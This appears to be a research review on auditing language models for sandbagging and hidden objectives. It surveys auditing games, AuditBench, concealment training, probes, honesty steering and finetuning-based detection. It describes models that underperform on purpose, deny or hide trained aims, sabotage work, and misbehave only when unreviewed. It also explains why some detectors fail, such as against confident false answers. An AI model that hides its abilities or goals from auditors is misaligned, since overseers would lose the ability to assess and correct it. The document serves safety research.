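*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether three small models would score below chance when told to underperform on exam questions with ten options each. None scored significantly below the 10% expected from guessing in any of four subjects, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction, though they were able to avoid correct answers, since they scored as low as 2.4% and 3% when told to pick the least likely answer. The instruction to underperform also told the models to act like a much weaker model, which would score about 10%, so scoring below that would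 have been a poor imitation.

The third model, Llama 3 8B, did comply, but mostly by favouring certain letters. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, repeated the test and then moved every answer to a different letter. The model chose E for 51% of the questions in the original order and 50% after the move. It got 72% right when the correct answer was E, far better than the 38% it scored when it was trying, but only 4% right when the correct answer was A.

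An inspector could notice a preference for one letter without knowing any of the answers. But the planned test of whether individual answers stayed on the same letter was inconclusive, and nobody knows how often an honest model would show the same preference. A model that does not know the answers may also favour one letter. Cacioli expects the sign to be less useful on more sophisticated models, which could choose wrong answers by their content.

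*Same Question, Different Lies* makes a comparison that *Seamless Deception* lacked, between models that hide knowledge and models that don't have it. The method is to ask the same question in several wordings, convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how far apart the answers are on average. The idea is that a model that can't do something will fail in much the same way each time, while one that is pretending must choose how to fail and will choose differently. The method needs no examples of sandbagging to learn from, and it worked in tests where other methods that use only a model's text had failed.

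Human suspects do the reverse, memorising a false story and repeating it. A model can't remember what it said before the inspector reset the conversation. A model that followed a fixed rule, such as always giving the same refusal, could still be consistent, and this check would probably miss it.

Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* that a consistency check of this kind caught 67% of sandbagging with a 5% false-alarm rate. In the first worked example, a trace check with the same false-alarm rate had to catch more than 64% of hiders to make hiding backfire, so this check would barely succeed. The margin is too small to rely on, and the 5% rate would have to hold for models that really lack the ability as well as for capable models that are trying.

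The same study gives a strong reason to distrust classifiers trained on labelled text. One classifier caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and deceptive answers came from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same model. It had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, and it separated two honest models just as confidently. Lin and colleagues found a related problem when they had another model rate how suspicious the answers were. The rater tended to score wrong answers as more suspicious, so a passive defect would have looked suspicious too.

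Even a good check on a model's output may work only when the model conceals poorly. In Dingeto's study, a detector that used only outputs did about as well as one that read activations on the two models built by other researchers, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86. These models gave their false answers with low confidence, which showed in the probabilities they assigned to the options. On a model that Dingeto had trained to underperform, the same kind of detector scored only 0.65, and its score fell closer to chance as the model gave false answers with more confidence.

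## Are models trained to conceal harder to audit?

The detectors in the last two sections usually relied on someone who had labelled the lies or knew which subject the model was concealing information about. An inspector of a new language model seldom knows what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. Researchers simulate this situation with an auditing game, in which one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Because the first team knows the answer, researchers can count misses as well as catches, which they cannot do with a survey of detected frauds.

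### A model that used to admit its aim

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden aim, which was to get high scores from the reward models that grade its answers in training. The trainers first taught the model that reward models have 52 flaws, all invented, such as rating recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited flaws it had not been trained to exploit, so it had learned the general aim as well as the 47 specific behaviours.

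At this stage the model freely admitted its aim, so an auditor could have discovered it by asking. The trainers therefore taught the model never to give its real reasons, partly by telling it that reward models penalise admitting them. After this training, when an auditor asked why it had put chocolate in sushi, it gave depth of flavour as the reason instead of its real aim.

The three teams that could search a sample of the model's training data found the aim and listed the flaws. The fourth team could not search the data, and it failed. The breakthrough was finding the few documents that described the flaws, which one researcher on the best-performing team did in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with possibly concerning behaviours, then looked through the sparse autoencoder features that the sentence activated until one led to the documents. But Anthropic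 later found that searching the training data for passages similar in meaning to that sentence worked just as well.

The features were more useful for explaining a particular reply. Searching the training data for text resembling an omelette recipe with chocolate in it returns only other recipes. But features about reward-model flaws were active while the model wrote such a recipe, and switching them on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

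This evidence came from the model's aim and the training behind it, so it would have existed even if the model had continued to admit everything. Auditors found a more likely trace of concealment when they wrote the start of the model's reply as if the model were making private notes on what not to mention. The model sometimes continued by writing that it should avoid mentioning reward models. A model with nothing to conceal would not need such a rule, although it might invent one to complete the sentence.

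Concealment training clearly made this model harder to audit, since one question would have exposed the earlier version. The game can't show how much harder, because no team audited that version.

### Models that fail tests on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports a game from 2025 in which the auditors did much worse. They had to decide which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, had learned to imitate the answers of a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, unless the input contained a password. The other three were honest, but the opposing team had tried to make them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives and Maple sometimes switched languages. Yew was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look like a larger model.

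The auditors first spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and running probes on the activations. They then had up to 80 more person-hours, when they could also train the models further. The table shows how confident they were that each model was underperforming on purpose.

| Model | Truth | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
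| Cedar | Hid its ability on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid its ability on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

A correct verdict required at least 90% confidence for a guilty model and at most 50% for an honest one, so the auditors classified one model correctly at first and two in the end. (They probably exaggerated their confidence to meet these thresholds.)

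Cedar and Yew both answered like a small model, but only Cedar could have done better. If a real lack of ability counts as a passive defect, this is close to the comparison that most studies omit. The auditors thought Yew was hiding something, and before they could train the models, they named Cedar as the only one fit to release. One pair proves little, and the auditors had expected every model to be stronger than Llama 3.1 8B, so a weak one looked suspicious.

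Relying on text alone misled the auditors most, because new prompts raised some honest models' scores as much as Cedar's. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, but double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

Further training worked best. The auditors trained Cedar repeatedly on a single correct answer from a test, and it then performed even better than it did with the password. The same method would have raised Oak's score on hacking tasks by about 35 percentage points, but the auditors ran out of time to try it. It also raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, although Baobab was not hiding any ability, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model was doing so.

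In an earlier practice game, the underperforming models had learned from a model that followed instructions to do badly, and the honest models had no distracting habits. The auditors caught one of the two underperformers, moderately suspected the other and accused no honest model. Auditors' success therefore seems to depend heavily on how well the underperformers conceal what they are doing and how distracting the honest models' habits are.

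### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Too few games have been run with human auditors to separate the effects of different kinds of training. *AuditBench* therefore uses a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor, because it can repeat an audit many times. Haiku investigates 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy.

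To implant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on 40,000 invented documents describing a fictional model that behaved that way, and others on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour.

Each test model then received one of two strengths of concealment training. Another language model tried to extract confessions from it, and a third rewrote those confessions to remove anything revealing. The weaker version trained the test model to imitate the rewritten replies, and the stronger version also trained it to avoid the original confessions. Implanting each of 14 behaviours in two ways, with two strengths of concealment training, produced 56 models.

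Concealment training reduced confessions. In a March 2026 summary of *AuditBench*, models that had learned from documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts before concealment training and about 2% after the stronger kind. For models that had learned from conversations, the rate fell from about 9% to 1%. These figures appear to predate a correction. The researchers found that about 11% of the examples in the stronger training taught the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, so they retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The audit results below come from the corrected version.

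The auditor made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of the auditor's final 10 guesses described the behaviour. The average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. It was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training.

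### How much of the gap is due to concealment?

The two groups differ in both respects, so the 29-point gap can't be attributed to concealment alone. Results from the most successful tool allow a cleaner comparison. This tool had another model write many openings of ordinary text, which the test model continued outside any chat. When it was used on document-trained models, 86.6% of audits succeeded with weaker concealment and 82.6% with stronger concealment, a difference of four points.

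The implanting method mattered far more for this tool. Its success rate across all 56 models was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on conversation-trained models and about 85% on document-trained ones. This is probably because a model trained on documents tends to reproduce them when it continues a piece of text. The tool found traces of the training, much as Minder and colleagues did with their cake-baking model.

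The success rate of an auditor that could only chat with the model depended less on how the behaviour had been implanted. With weaker concealment, it succeeded 40.2% of the time on document-trained models and about 34% on conversation-trained ones, an average of about 37%. Its overall rate was 35.5%, so its average on the strongly concealed models must have been about 34%.

The drop was probably larger for some models than this small average suggests. In the hardest group, most tools did worse than chatting alone and none beat it by more than 2.1 points, so chatting alone probably succeeded only slightly more often than the group's 22.2% average. If so, stronger concealment made conversation-trained models noticeably harder to audit by chat but had little or no such effect on document-trained ones.

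Concealment training had a clearer effect on tools that read or alter a model's activations. The table compares the auditor's average success rate across five of these tools with its success rate from chatting alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Weaker concealment | Stronger concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 6.7 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | About the same | 3.8 points lower |

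A tool can make an audit worse because the auditor has limited time and may spend it on false leads. Even useful evidence did not always help. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about competitive programming in that model, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

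### Hiding a behaviour or losing track of it

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found that hidden behaviours were harder to detect in document-trained *AuditBench* models with stronger concealment training. They used a tool that translates activations into text, and applied it just after starting the model's reply with words about guarding a secret goal. The translation named the hidden behaviour 5–6% of the time for strongly concealed models, 32–41% for weakly concealed ones, and more often still for models with no concealment training. This is the opposite of what we would expect if concealment took extra work inside a model and so gave internal tools more to find.

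Prasanna and colleagues think the training probably made the strongly concealed models less aware of their own behaviour, rather than better at keeping the secret out of their activations, but they are not certain. If they are right, these models are hard to audit partly because they have little knowledge of their behaviour for an auditor to find, like Smith and colleagues' model with a trained response to the name Alice.

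The stronger training also seems to have had a side effect that could help an inspector. These models showed their hidden behaviours more often in reply to everyday requests, sometimes where the behaviours made no sense. When a user asked for help editing a sentence about a restaurant's prices, the model whose hidden behaviour was promoting animal welfare edited it, then encouraged the user to look into where the restaurant got its ingredients. This side effect may help explain why chatting remained effective on the document-trained models. It comes from clumsy training, though, and if Prasanna and colleagues used the models from before the correction, the faulty examples may have contributed to it.

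### Behaviours found without a confession

In *AuditBench*, the auditor reliably identified flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond just by reading the model's ordinary replies. It also found the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts without special tools. Concealment training hardly reduced the success of the ordinary check for these behaviours, because the models still showed the behaviours they were trained not to admit.

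That was partly by design, because the concealment training included 1,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour so that the model would not lose it. But a model that acted to escape an audit would presumably stop flattering people during an inspection, and the ordinary check would then find much less.

Behaviours that appeared only in special circumstances were harder to find. One model gave Anthropic's researchers only praise and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. With a tool that had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one weakly concealed version and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the auditor knew whom to impersonate. This clue probably came from what the model had learned about its behaviour, since its concealment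 training only taught it what to leave out of its own replies.

### Admitting faults that aren't there

Because the models deny their behaviours, *AuditBench* tried to make them more honest through steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's activations while it writes. It calculated this pattern from the difference between an honest reply and a deceptive one. With honesty steering, the auditor's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

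The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have. The auditor noticed that the steered and normal replies differed, assumed the steered reply was true, and investigated problems that did not exist. Steering therefore seems to have raised the false-alarm rate along with the number of confessions.

Models can also make false confessions without steering. Prasanna and colleagues questioned the original Llama model, which had no implanted behaviour, after instructing it not to deny having a goal. Llama usually claimed a vague one, such as keeping users engaged. They gave 50 of its answers to a language model acting as auditor and repeated this with different samples. The auditor correctly concluded that there was no hidden behaviour only 8% of the time. When Llama was questioned under two gentler instructions, the auditor reached the correct conclusion about half the time.

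Better steering may avoid some of the problem. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, derived their pattern from 50 situations in which a model either admitted or dodged responsibility for a mistake. They altered only the tokens whose activations looked dishonest, whereas the *AuditBench* tool altered every token. Their method doubled the discovery rate for hidden behaviours in the *AuditBench* models, so the earlier failure is more evidence against one version of honesty steering than against honesty steering in general. But the discovery rate does not measure how often a model with no hidden behaviour would confess to one.

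### The missing comparison

The *AuditBench* auditor investigated only models that had received some concealment training. The study can therefore compare stronger with weaker concealment, but it can't compare models trained to conceal a defect with models that have a defect but weren't trained to conceal it.

The closest thing to an audit of unconcealed faults is a game that Anthropic ran with its own models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but not to evade audits. A human auditor, given two hours and reports from an automated auditor, correctly classified all three saboteurs and two harmless models.

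On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended to sabotage, but left this evidence out when it summarised about 2,100 test conversations. The human auditor recovered it by reading the most suspicious conversations. So an inspector can miss faults that nobody trained an AI model to hide, just as radiologists can miss visible tumours.

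The models, behaviours and auditors all differed from those in *AuditBench*, so comparing this perfect score with the 22–51% there doesn't show that concealment caused the difference. The saboteurs were also not pure passive defects, because they had learned from examples by a model that was told not to discuss its sabotage openly and, for two of them, was also told to make its sabotage hard to detect.

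A fair test would run the same auditor on the *AuditBench* models before and after concealment training. The earlier versions already exist, since the researchers measured how often they confessed. Those confession rates suggest that the document-trained models would prove harder to audit after concealment training. If each question had an independent 51% chance of producing a confession, three questions would produce at least one 88% of the time. The real chance would be lower, because some models confess much more readily than others, but it would probably still exceed the 40% success rate of an auditor that could only chat with the weakly concealed versions. The result is harder to predict for conversation-trained models, which seldom confessed even before concealment training.

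### Training as an independent check

Models that have learned to resist questions do not necessarily resist further training. Training on one correct answer had already restored Cedar's abilities, and two methods from late 2026 use the same weakness to look for other hidden behaviours.

Prasanna and colleagues trained fresh copies of Llama to imitate weakly concealed models' replies to everyday requests. When instructed not to deny having a goal, the concealed models confessed on about 22% of questions, while the copies' confession rate peaked at 65% during training. Some copies confessed more at first and less later, perhaps because they learned the behaviour before they learned to hide it. Copies of strongly concealed models reached only 7%, as we would expect if the originals had largely lost awareness of their behaviour.

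*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test for a hidden behaviour without relying on confessions. An auditor who suspects a behaviour writes a few hundred blatant examples of it and trains the model on them, changing only a small random share of the adjustable parameters, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the behaviour picks it up more readily than one that does not. This difference disappears if training changes too few parameters, because neither model learns the behaviour, or too many, because both do.

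In their first test, five models misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review their replies. Ten ways of tricking the models into revealing this could not distinguish them from harmless versions, but the limited training separated all five pairs. It also separated seven *AuditBench* models from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model they were built on. These seven were conversation-trained and strongly concealed, the hardest combination in the benchmark, although Kane and colleagues had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly. The training examples covered only subjects related to the behaviour, such as arguments for releasing powerful AI quickly for the model that opposed AI regulation.

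The method also worked on a behaviour that no experimenter had implanted. A larger Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run, and earlier researchers found prompts that triggered this only after a huge search. When training could change only 5% of the parameters, the model made false claims at 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the search had not found.

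This is a better way of finding the fault itself, and it should work equally well whether or not anyone has tried to hide the fault. In the earlier condition, it would raise s₁, the share of concealed targets that the ordinary check finds, without needing any trace of the hiding. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. There, the auditor would first have to guess which behaviour to test for, and few would think to write 200 examples of something as specific as unnecessary chocolate.
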